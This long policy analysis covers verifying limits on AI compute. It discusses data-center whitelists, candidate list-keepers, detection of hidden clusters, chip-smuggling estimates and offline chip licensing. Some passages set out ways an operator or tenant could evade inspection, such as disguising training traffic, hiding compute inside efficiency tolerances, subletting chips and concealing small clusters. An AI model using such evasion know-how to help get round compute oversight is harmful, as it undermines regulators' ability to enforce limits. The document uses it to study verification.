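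A security review would also have to cover more than physical and network security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has separate headings for hardware supply, software supply, energy, staff and side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as a change in power draw, that can reveal what a machine is doing. Inspectors may want to read the same signals, so the rules have to specify who can install a power meter and who sees the readings.

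The inventory is the easiest part to check. An inspector can pick entries at random from the operator's list, ask to see those chips and compare their serial numbers with factory and sales records. If 200 of the 20,000 chips were missing, checking 300 entries would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. A strict threshold would require many more checks. Under MIRI's limit, 17 missing chips would be enough for an illegal cluster, and the inspector would have to check about 3,200 entries to have the same chance of noticing the loss. Plan A would also require permission to resell chips, so any change in the inventory between visits would have to match an approved sale or a broken chip that the operator had kept.

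Plan A would put the size of each training run in a public database. Researchers and competitors could then spot implausible entries, but they would also learn roughly how much each developer was spending. Heim and colleagues are more cautious and would have operators collect only selected, high-level records. A compromise would be to publish the size of the largest runs and give the tenants' names only to the regulator.

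Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first. They doubt that reports sent over a network can replace visits, because an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to update the firmware.

The last part of the application should explain how the operator can lose its place on the whitelist. False inventories, unreported tenants and secret transfers of chips are obvious grounds for removal, but a late form probably isn't. Refusing entry to inspectors should also count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regime can presume that a party which won't cooperate has broken the rules, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does.

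If the regulator removed the company in this example from the list, its 20,000 H100s would remain in a building that is no longer approved, which is what the threshold is meant to prevent. Cutting the power would solve that, but it would also shut down every honest tenant, so a regulator might leave a bad operator on the list instead. Each applicant could therefore name another listed operator that has agreed to take over the site if necessary.

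### An approved operator with an unapproved tenant

A company that could never get onto the whitelist might still rent 5,000 H100s from this operator. Running at half their peak speed, the chips would complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about six and a half weeks. The guards and the accurate inventory would not prevent this, because nobody would have stolen or moved a chip.

Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record their sales in a database that doctors can consult. The comparison is a good one for the operator's duties, but it also shows their limits, because a pharmacist can check a prescription without knowing whether the patient will sell the pills.

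The simplest remedy is to apply the density threshold to users as well as owners. If a company needs approval to own more than 1,000 H100s in one cluster, it should also need approval to rent that many. Otherwise the whitelist would cover data center owners but not the customers who train models on their chips.

This requires operators to know who their customers are. President Biden's 2023 order would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend these duties to cover domestic customers who use frontier amounts of compute. They expect the duties to affect only customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars, which keeps the burden small. But a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, so checks that start at tens of millions would miss many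 of the runs MIRI wants to ban.

Tenants can also sublet. If one customer rents 3,000 H100s and passes 500 to each of six companies, the operator has checked only one of the seven businesses. A contract could require the first tenant to identify the others, and the operator could add up the chips used by companies with the same owner. Heim and colleagues concentrate on services that let customers decide what the hardware does, and leave out those that only offer a finished model. That is sensible if the worry is training, but it leaves a gap if the worry is how many copies of a dangerous model somebody can run.

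Once the operator knows who the tenant is, it can also learn about the workload without reading any code. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data, which cloud companies mostly have already, could show both the type of workload and the compute it has used. The bill alone is enough to calculate an upper limit on that compute. Five thousand H100s rented for six and a half weeks can't have performed more than about 2 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, whatever the tenant ran on them. A regulator could use that figure to decide which tenants to examine more closely.

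The type of workload is less certain. Heavy traffic between chips usually points to training, but a tenant might slow its training down or add meaningless traffic to disguise it. Reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, also blurs the line between training and inference. A model produces many answers, and developers then train it on how well it did. Much of that work is ordinary inference, so a site that appears to be answering questions may be producing training material for a more capable model. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

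The operator cannot learn other facts unless the customer opens its files, such as what kind of data went into the model and whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. An operator could truthfully report that a customer had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for training without knowing whether the result was a weather model or a system that can write computer viruses.

Operators may not want to examine their tenants closely either, since reporting a large one could mean losing it. An operator may also do more than rent computing power to a developer, because most leading AI research takes place at the big cloud companies or in partnership with them. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. An operator can keep the records in such cases, but somebody else should check them.

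### Checking declared work

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that a company's declared work is what the company says it is and that no other large-scale work took place. At a listed site, confirming the second means accounting for all the time the chips were running.

A check using equipment outside the AI chips might go like this:

1. The tenant records its starting model, data, code and results, and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match if the tenant changed the file later.
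2. The inspector chooses pieces of the work at random. A separate group of secured computers repeats them, and the inspector compares the results with the tenant's.
3. Sensors such as power meters give an estimate of how much the site's chips computed in total. The inspector compares this with the sum of all the declared work.
4. If the rules require safety tests, the inspector has them run on the model whose history has just been confirmed.

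Repeating a small sample of the work is a good way to catch large frauds. Suppose the secured computers repeat one piece in every thousand. The chance that the sample misses every fake is less than 1% if the tenant has faked 5,000 pieces, but about 90% if it has faked only 100. Fines or removal for a single proven fake would help, but small frauds would still often succeed.

The comparison with the site's total is meant to find work that the tenant never declared, but it depends on knowing how efficiently the chips ran. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in thirty days. If the tenant says they averaged 40% of full speed and the inspector thinks 45% was possible, the difference is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is more than MIRI's limit for an entire training run. With a ban at 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path*, the same difference would matter little, because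 a tenant hiding work in that gap would need more than sixty years to reach the limit. A strict limit on training is therefore harder to verify, even when every chip is in a listed building.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger projects, which they define as those using thousands of chips for multiple months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times MIRI's limit. Smaller prohibited runs would need other checks, such as a permanent inspector or a cap on how many chips one tenant may connect.

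Several technical problems remain. AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding differences can make an honest calculation come out slightly differently the second time. If the inspector tolerates small differences, a cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance. A tenant might also design data and code to pass a partial repeat while doing something else. It could also explain away missing computing time by claiming that its chips performed the same operations twice. Baker and colleagues outline possible answers to every difficulty they identify, but these are not yet a working system.

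To repeat the work, the secured computers have to run the tenant's code, which may contain its most valuable secrets. The tenant will want proof that the computers can't leak anything, and the inspector will want proof that the tenant hasn't tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides help to secure.

Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Some taps could work with existing machines, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Chips could also keep signed records of their own work, if both sides trusted the chipmaker.

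Other methods depend on people: whistleblower protections and rewards, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. They need little new technology, so a whitelist could use them from its first day. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. They are therefore more promising at a site where hundreds of engineers work on one project than at a rented cluster, where the operator's technicians may know nothing about the model and the tenant's researchers may live in another country.

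Inspectors could have the rest within a few years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) starts from pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify rules on data centers in that time if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would require special-purpose verification hardware inside the buildings. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take only one or two years, though its author has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

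Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more doubtful. He cites Plan A's own assessment of its verification methods, in which core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is not on track. This is a good reason not to write a law that assumes the equipment exists, though it doesn't contradict the Oxford estimate, which depends on a serious effort that has apparently yet to begin. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper has not been peer reviewed, also think cheats could probably evade both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until there is substantial progress.

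An operator applying now could prove who it is, what hardware it has and what it bills its tenants. To check what that hardware is running, the regulator would have to rely mostly on access, staff interviews and the threat of revoking the operator's right to operate.

### Five possible keepers

Whoever keeps the list has to understand the evidence, resist pressure and deal fairly with companies it rejects. The table gives a rough judgment of each candidate.

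| Keeper | Information | Conflict of interest | Staff | Speed | Appeals | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National export agency | Good on exports, poor on sites at home | Trade deals and rivalry with other states | Has many other duties | Slow | Limited | Low |
| Chipmaker | Very good on its own sales | Profits from each approval | Many engineers, few inspectors | Fast | Whatever the contract allows | Low in rival states |
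| International agency | As good as its access | Member states may use it to spy | Would have to recruit | Slow | Could be strong | High |
| Joint US-China body | Good in both countries | Each side gains by slowing the other | Two governments can supply them | Fast until they disagree | Difficult | Low elsewhere |
| Industry self-regulator | Strong on technology | Members judge their competitors | Can pay well | Fast | Private | Mixed |

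#### A national export agency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already decides who may receive American chips abroad, and sellers take it seriously because it can punish them. That makes it a natural choice to keep the list if the goal is to deny chips to certain buyers. It is poorly suited to overseeing AI development, because its job is to control exports and a dangerous training run in Texas doesn't involve one. Its decisions can also serve other purposes, as when approvals for the UAE followed a promise of investment. A rejected company has limited recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rules on court review of government agencies.

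Companies also dislike giving commercial secrets to a foreign government. Fudan University, in Shanghai, makes this complaint about a BIS plan under which projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably need prior American approval. Applicants would have to disclose sensitive details, including the data center's exact purpose, in what Fudan considers a largely one-way arrangement. A company in Kuala Lumpur could make the same complaint, though one would expect a Chinese university to object, since China is the main target of American chip controls.

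CSIS also warns that the AI Diffusion Rule could help China lead a rival set of AI technologies, many of them open-source. Malaysia was on its way to becoming the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had also built their AI plans around better access to compute. If a whitelist drives operators to other suppliers, whoever keeps the list will have less information than before.

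#### The chipmaker

A chipmaker knows what it has sold and to whom, and it can refuse an order within the hour. But it knows less once a customer resells or rents out the chips. Each chipmaker would also keep its own list, so a buyer that Nvidia rejected could try AMD or Huawei.

Chipmakers have a conflict of interest with both large and small customers. A company that earns billions from one customer will be slow to suspect it. A small customer may bring in less profit than it costs to investigate, in which case the safest commercial decision is to stop selling to it, even if it has done nothing wrong. Chipmakers should certainly have to check the whitelist before they ship anything, but it is much less clear that they should decide who is on it.

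#### An international agency

The main attraction of an international agency is that it could apply the same standard in Texas, Shenzhen and Johor. It would also let an operator in a small country complain to someone other than a foreign trade official.

The agency's workload depends heavily on how it inspects. If 500 sites were listed, 80 inspectors in 20 teams of four could give each site one two-week visit a year. But keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people, so a permanent post at every site would need about 2,500. A low threshold would increase both numbers. The agency could save effort by certifying national regulators, as Belfield proposes, and sending its own inspectors only to a random selection of sites.

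The agency would probably be slow to start, because many governments would have to agree on its powers and budget. Members would also worry, reasonably, about spies among the inspectors, and this would affect how much the agency was allowed to see.

#### A joint US-China body

*Introducing Plan A* proposes a more direct approach. Each country would send auditors to the other's licensed data centers, and auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to those data centers. American auditors in Shenzhen and Chinese auditors in Texas would have good reason to look carefully. With only two governments involved, they could also change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues give the same reason for keeping the council in charge of their agreement small.

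The difficulty comes when the two governments disagree. Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips in a listed data center. Baker and colleagues would be more careful with tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, for example by making several parties approve any action. A government that can act alone might shut down the other's AI companies during a quarrel over Taiwan, but if both have to agree, the one that is cheating can refuse. A possible compromise is to let either government stop a site for three days while a panel examines the evidence, with a penalty for false alarms. The panel would need members whom both governments trust.

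Friedman raises this problem for the plan as a whole. He argues that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes, even though supporters call the plan "trustless", meaning that neither side has to rely on the other's good faith. Friedman is right, although the same would be true of any list. A joint body can reduce the trust required, because each side checks for itself.

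The arrangement is less attractive to other countries. *Introducing Plan A* offers them data centers on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth, in return for accepting less than a real vote. That may be enough for a country with no AI industry. But if China wanted an Indian operator off the list, the operator would have no obvious place to appeal unless India had negotiated a right of appeal before joining.

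#### An industry self-regulator

The companies that build data centers know more about them than any government does, and they can afford good engineers. They could agree on a standard, set up a body to maintain the whitelist, and pay outside auditors to inspect their data centers.

They would also decide whether a new competitor could buy enough chips to compete. Outside auditors only help if they are independent, and an auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient. The self-regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, but it would still have trouble expelling one of its largest members.

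Heim and colleagues note that governments already use private companies in this way, for instance when banks check for money laundering or airlines check passengers' identities. But those companies carry out rules that a public authority made. Heim and colleagues also suggest that standards developed by industry could reassure customers about privacy. Setting standards seems like a better job for a self-regulator than keeping the list. It could specify how to count chips or protect a tenant's code, and let somebody with less to gain decide who is trustworthy.

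### Nvidia's list and Megaspeed

In 2026, Nvidia reportedly cut the number of its approved customers in Asia by more than half. If the report is right, a chipmaker can act quickly, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the cuts were justified. Nvidia may have approved too many doubtful companies before, or it may have dropped sound ones because checking them was expensive or the legal risk had grown. Without published criteria, a rejected customer can't tell which of these happened or what it would have to change.

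A public agency would probably have taken much longer to remove so many names. It might also have had to give reasons, publish the new list and let each company reply before the decision became final. This matters more for a whitelist than for an ordinary sales list, because a company removed from a whitelist can't lawfully buy elsewhere.

A customer cut from a seller's list still has the chips it already bought. If that customer runs a large cluster, a seller such as Nvidia might lose contact with it just when a regulator would most like to know what it is doing. If whoever kept the list had the power to inspect, they could stop new deliveries and continue inspecting the customer's data centers.

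A fair whitelist needs a way to deal with operators that are under investigation but may be innocent. Megaspeed, for example, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, came under investigation over allegations that it had helped Chinese companies evade American export controls. Nvidia has said that it found no sign that anyone had diverted the chips.

An allegation like this could mean that chips went secretly to China, or that they stayed in a data center abroad while Chinese customers used them over the internet. An inspector could investigate the first possibility by counting chips and checking serial numbers. To investigate the second, the inspector would need contracts, bills and the names of the tenants' owners, because every chip could still be accounted for.

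Each keeper of the list would handle the Megaspeed case differently. Nvidia could compare its sales records with what it found at Megaspeed's sites, but it has no power to search them and would be investigating a source of its own revenue. BIS could threaten to cut off future supplies, but it would need the host government's help to enter a building in Singapore or Malaysia. A self-regulator's members would include Megaspeed's rivals. An international agency could send inspectors from countries with no stake in the outcome, if the host country agreed to admit them.

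The joint US-China body might not object to the tenants' nationality. Under an oversight plan, a Chinese company could rent chips in a listed data center if it declared the work and stayed within the limits. Inspectors would check whether all the chips were there and what they had been computing.

The list needs a status between approved and removed, whoever keeps it. An operator under investigation could keep serving its existing tenants while the regulator blocked new chip deliveries, counted the operator's chips within a few days and demanded the names of all large customers. The regulator should have a deadline, perhaps ninety days, to produce evidence or restore the operator's full status. Otherwise an accusation from a competitor or a hostile government would be almost as damaging as a proven violation.

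## Could anyone find a cluster that is not on the list?

Outsiders could probably find an unlisted cluster of 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 would be much harder to find, and one of 100 is almost impossible to tell from ordinary commercial premises. The proposed limits for unsupervised clusters range from 16 to 1,000 H100s, and outside observation would detect clusters of those sizes poorly or not at all. A regulator with a low threshold would have to rely on sales records, informants and the cooperation of other governments.

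### Why detection fails first

The table shows how well Koopmanschap and Barten think each of their three tasks could still be done as the threshold falls, and how many kinds of measure they found for each task in eight proposals.

| Task | Kinds of measure proposed | Last resort | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop listed sites from breaking the rules | 15 | Cut the power | More sites to monitor, at greater cost |
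| Send all new chips to listed sites | 11 | Halt chip production | Secret chip factories eventually become possible |
| Find existing chips elsewhere | 8 | None | Sites look like ordinary buildings |

The first two tasks concern chips that the regulator already knows about. Inspectors can watch a known site of any size, and governments can monitor or close the few factories that make new chips. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. Even if simpler factories became good enough, they would be easier to find than the clusters that used their chips, so hidden clusters would become a problem first.

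The third task is finding unlisted clusters, and shutdown can't serve as a last resort here because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. But if every new chip goes to a listed site, the regulator only has to find the chips that people bought before the rule began.

Koopmanschap and Barten may be too confident about controlling known data centers. They treat the proposed controls as sufficient, mostly because a total shutdown would always work, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. But a regulator that wants a site to keep serving customers needs verification methods that are still unfinished. Their view that finding unlisted clusters is harder is still plausible, because a regulator that doubts a known site can at least send someone to it.

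Finding hidden sites is the task that fails first, and the eight proposals cover it least. Six include satellite monitoring, five include checks of electricity records and five include protection for whistleblowers. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden sites. Both would track chips from the factory, which doesn't help find chips already sold.

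### What a site shows from outside

A cluster's most visible signs are the electricity it uses and the equipment that removes its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe both for clusters of three sizes. The floor space for 1,000 H100s is scaled down from their figure for 10,000.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Floor space | Who else has such equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 2,000 m² | Mostly very large buildings |
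| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | About 200 m² | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | One 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The power figures are rounded, and 10,000 H100s in ordinary servers would draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling.

The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100s is far larger than normal for the size of building that houses them. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres would therefore look odd in a satellite image.

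Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s wouldn't have them. It would use chillers like those on about 3% of American commercial buildings. The country had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, so roughly 180,000 would have similar equipment. For a cluster of 100 H100s, the number rises to about 2.5 million.

Electricity use follows the same pattern. A data center draws nearly constant power, while an office uses much less in the evening. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power on this scale, as do many of the 137 cryptocurrency mines identified by the US government. Inspectors could check a list of that length. At 100 kilowatts, the United States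 alone has millions of comparable customers, including shops with large refrigerators.

Combining the two signs narrows the search. If each sign flagged one ordinary building in twenty, and the two were unrelated, only one building in 400 would show both. That would cut 5.9 million American buildings to about 15,000. In practice more would remain, because the signs overlap. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has both heavy cooling and a steady load.

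### How good is the evidence for 10,000?

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites is a tiny sample, since a program that finds half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might be able to find sites as small as 4 megawatts, or about 4,000 H100s.

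The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. If there were twenty, a program that normally misses one site in ten would still find them all about 12% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give a false alarm rate. If it were 1%, inspectors in a search of 100,000 buildings would be sent to about 1,000 with no data center.

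Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single piece of open research. They say the research shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100s, but it doesn't show that smaller sites are undetectable. A more thorough search might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

Other researchers have mostly studied much larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings with no clear signs of a data center. At the large sites, good commercial images show electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large circular fans of cooling towers. A building of similar size surrounded by loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse.

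These signs vary from place to place. Operators in hot countries may put substations indoors, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors everywhere, so cooling towers are the better sign. An analyst can roughly estimate a data center's capacity from an image, but can't tell whether it holds AI chips or stores bank records.

Epoch AI has searched for large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites it found hold only 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI wasn't looking for small sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a passage in which it acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A government inspectorate would have much better access to records, but 15% is still far below the 99% of AI compute that owners of large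 data centers could supposedly declare, so a regulator would depend heavily on those declarations.

The amount of compute that fits in a 10-megawatt site is also growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computers, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 megawatts. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and use 395 megawatts, or nearly 23,000 per 10 megawatts. So if satellites can find only sites above 10 megawatts, the largest cluster they miss will almost triple in computing power within two years.

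All these results assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

### Following the chips from factory to buyer

A regulator can also trace the chips. If factory and sales records show who bought them, the regulator can compare each buyer's purchases with the chips it has declared and ask about any difference. This works as well for small buildings as for large ones.

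According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Both figures are probably H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI (2026) describes a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents as roughly 5% of its total. (Another Epoch AI estimate gives 15.7 million for the whole world's stock in late 2025, but here it is only the part with known owners.)

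Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated total sales among the main buyers rather than tracing individual chips to their owners. Nvidia, for example, has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among those companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what some of them spend on equipment and buildings.

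Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller owners. Epoch AI thinks the most important of these are probably the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. Others include government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. Most of these owners have no reason to hide their computing power, so a regulator could find it by asking them.

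Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very approximate, because Epoch AI's correction alone was about a million H100-equivalents, after it had failed to subtract the software company Oracle's chips from the "other" category. A million chips would also be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000, or 62,500 clusters of 16.

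A whitelist requires more than knowing who owns the chips. Epoch AI's ownership data don't show which country a chip is in, and they list rented chips under the cloud company, not the customer using them. If a buyer secretly resells its chips, a count based on sales could still attribute them to the buyer.

That has happened on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways:

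- It added up the chips that indictments and news reports say had left legitimate trade, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave about 530,000.
- It estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how many each one sold. This gave about 700,000.

The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, although they use some of the same news reports. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists discover a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

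Counting chips can reveal a discrepancy that a satellite image can't, as it did with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A regulator would want to know where the other 50,000 are, although the gap doesn't prove smuggling and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

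Customs records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who bought the servers or which buildings they are in.

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. Shipments of Google's own AI chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Governments will have more existing chips to find if they wait to start tracking them.

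### Which methods need the host country's consent?

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main methods for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it needs from the host country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to its airspace |
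| Electricity records | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | Help from power companies |
| Informants and documents | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Depends on the source |

So the only method that never needs permission is also one of the first to fail.

Foreign inspectors can get electricity records only if the power companies or their government cooperate. Scher and colleagues think governments might agree, because these records are less sensitive than most intelligence. They would send inspectors to every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody had converted it into a data center. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and consider this too little for power records to reveal a secret site.

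A chip registry depends on owners telling the truth, so inspectors need other records to check it against. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a firm bought 2,000 H100s but declared only 1,200, inspectors could spot the discrepancy and visit the firm. The American government could demand Nvidia's records without asking the country where the chips ended up, but it would need China's help to get Huawei's. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of the records instead of getting full access.

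Public records of construction are often poor. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* says the United States has no public list of planned data centers, and that developers often use obscure holding companies. Meta, for example, has used the name Wildcat LLC. Laws requiring builders to name the real owner would make sites easier to find, but each country would have to pass its own.

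Whistleblowers can reveal a site of any size, though small sites employ fewer people who might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking on other countries, even for clusters of sixteen H100s, but only somewhat useful at home. They rate interviews and other human intelligence as more useful at home than abroad for all but the smallest clusters, presumably because a government can question people more freely on its own territory. Other countries can receive tips without the permission of the state where a site is located, but that state may be able to imprison the whistleblower. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore includes legal protection for whistleblowers among its four main ways to verify what AI developers do.

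An inspection can confirm that a site is a large data center, since this is obvious from inside. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, visits to sites that an inspector suspects. These need the host's consent, given at the time or in advance through a treaty. The UN board warns that governments may consider verification too intrusive, partly because the location and size of a computing site can reveal military secrets. Scher and Thiergart add that a rule covering every medium-sized data center would include some that run classified government networks. Most visits would also find no AI chips, because more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI work when they wrote in 2024.

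### How quickly could governments find everything?

Scher and colleagues think governments could be monitoring every cluster above 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days of a treaty taking effect, and every cluster above 16 within two years. Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its group would need to perform 10^24 operations, the size of training run they would ban. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

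| Clusters above | Deadline | Time for a cluster of this size to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | 731 days |

If everyone met the deadlines, a cluster of exactly 1,000 H100s couldn't complete a prohibited run before inspectors arrived. But a cluster of 9,000 has the same ten-day deadline and could finish in 31 hours.

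The first deadlines are easier to meet than they look, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100s before the treaty starts. Also, a few sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so governments could register most chips within days even if most clusters took much longer to register.

Scher and colleagues are hardly more optimistic about satellites than Koopmanschap and Barten, rating satellites and aircraft as only somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100s and of no use at 100. At those sizes they rely on compulsory reporting, sales records and police work, including undercover operations against illegal dealers. They would also pay owners to come forward. A small company could sell its chips to the government, or keep them and move them to a monitored building, perhaps with cheaper electricity. Paying owners may work better than searching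 for them, because most people who own a hundred chips don't want to break a treaty.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because they assume that a well-funded government is hiding the cluster. They think a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it could get the chips. They say that focusing on data centers may be enough for regulation within one country.

A government that regulates its own companies could therefore enforce a limit of around 100 H100s fairly well, using sales records, informants and the power to search. Rival governments can't assume each other's records are honest. With satellites alone, each could find the other's clusters only if they had about 10,000 H100s or more, so a lower limit between them would require access to each other's sites and sales records.

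## Could the chips themselves enforce the cap?

Chips can't enforce the cap yet. A regulator that can't find a hidden cluster would like the chips in it to report their location or stop working, and researchers have designed several ways to make them do so. The closest thing on the market is Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in. No chip on sale can block its own use in an oversized cluster. Designing a chip that needs a licence to run would take years, and replacing the chips already in use would take more years.

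### Offline licensing

An offline licence works rather like credit on a prepaid phone. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described the idea in 2024. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 review by the engineer Samar Ansari, a chip in their scheme would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. James Petrie has designed a stricter version in which the chip stops working altogether. In outline, the process would go like this:

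1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and stores the licensing authority's public key in it, so that the chip can recognise the authority's signature.
2. The chip generates a random number. The operator sends this number and the chip's identity to the authority, on a USB stick if necessary.
3. The authority checks that the chip belongs to an approved operator. It then signs a licence for that chip, that random number and a fixed amount of work.
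4. The chip checks the signature and begins counting its operations. The random number stops the operator from using the same licence twice.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator supplies a new licence.

A licence for 1.3 × 10^21 operations would last an H100 running at half speed about thirty days.

Licensing mainly helps enforce the whitelist. The authority could renew licences only for chips at listed sites, and a smuggled chip would become nearly useless once its allowance ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. Licensing does less to enforce the density threshold, because counting each chip's operations doesn't show how many chips are working together. Suppose a hundred owners each have sixteen H100s with month-long licences. If they combined their 1,600 chips, they could perform 2 × 10^24 operations before the licences expired, which is twice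 MIRI's limit for a training run. Shorter licences would reduce this problem, but late renewals would then interrupt more legitimate work.

The choice of 1% also matters for large clusters. On paper, 100,000 unlicensed H100s running at 1% of full speed would together be as fast as 1,000 licensed ones, the most Aguirre would allow without extra checks.

Some of the necessary technology already exists. The H100 can count its own operations, and it checks that its firmware (the basic code that runs the device) carries a valid signature. Intel sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features after purchase. But Ansari considers the H100's counters the weakest basis for licensing, because Nvidia built them for debugging and not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

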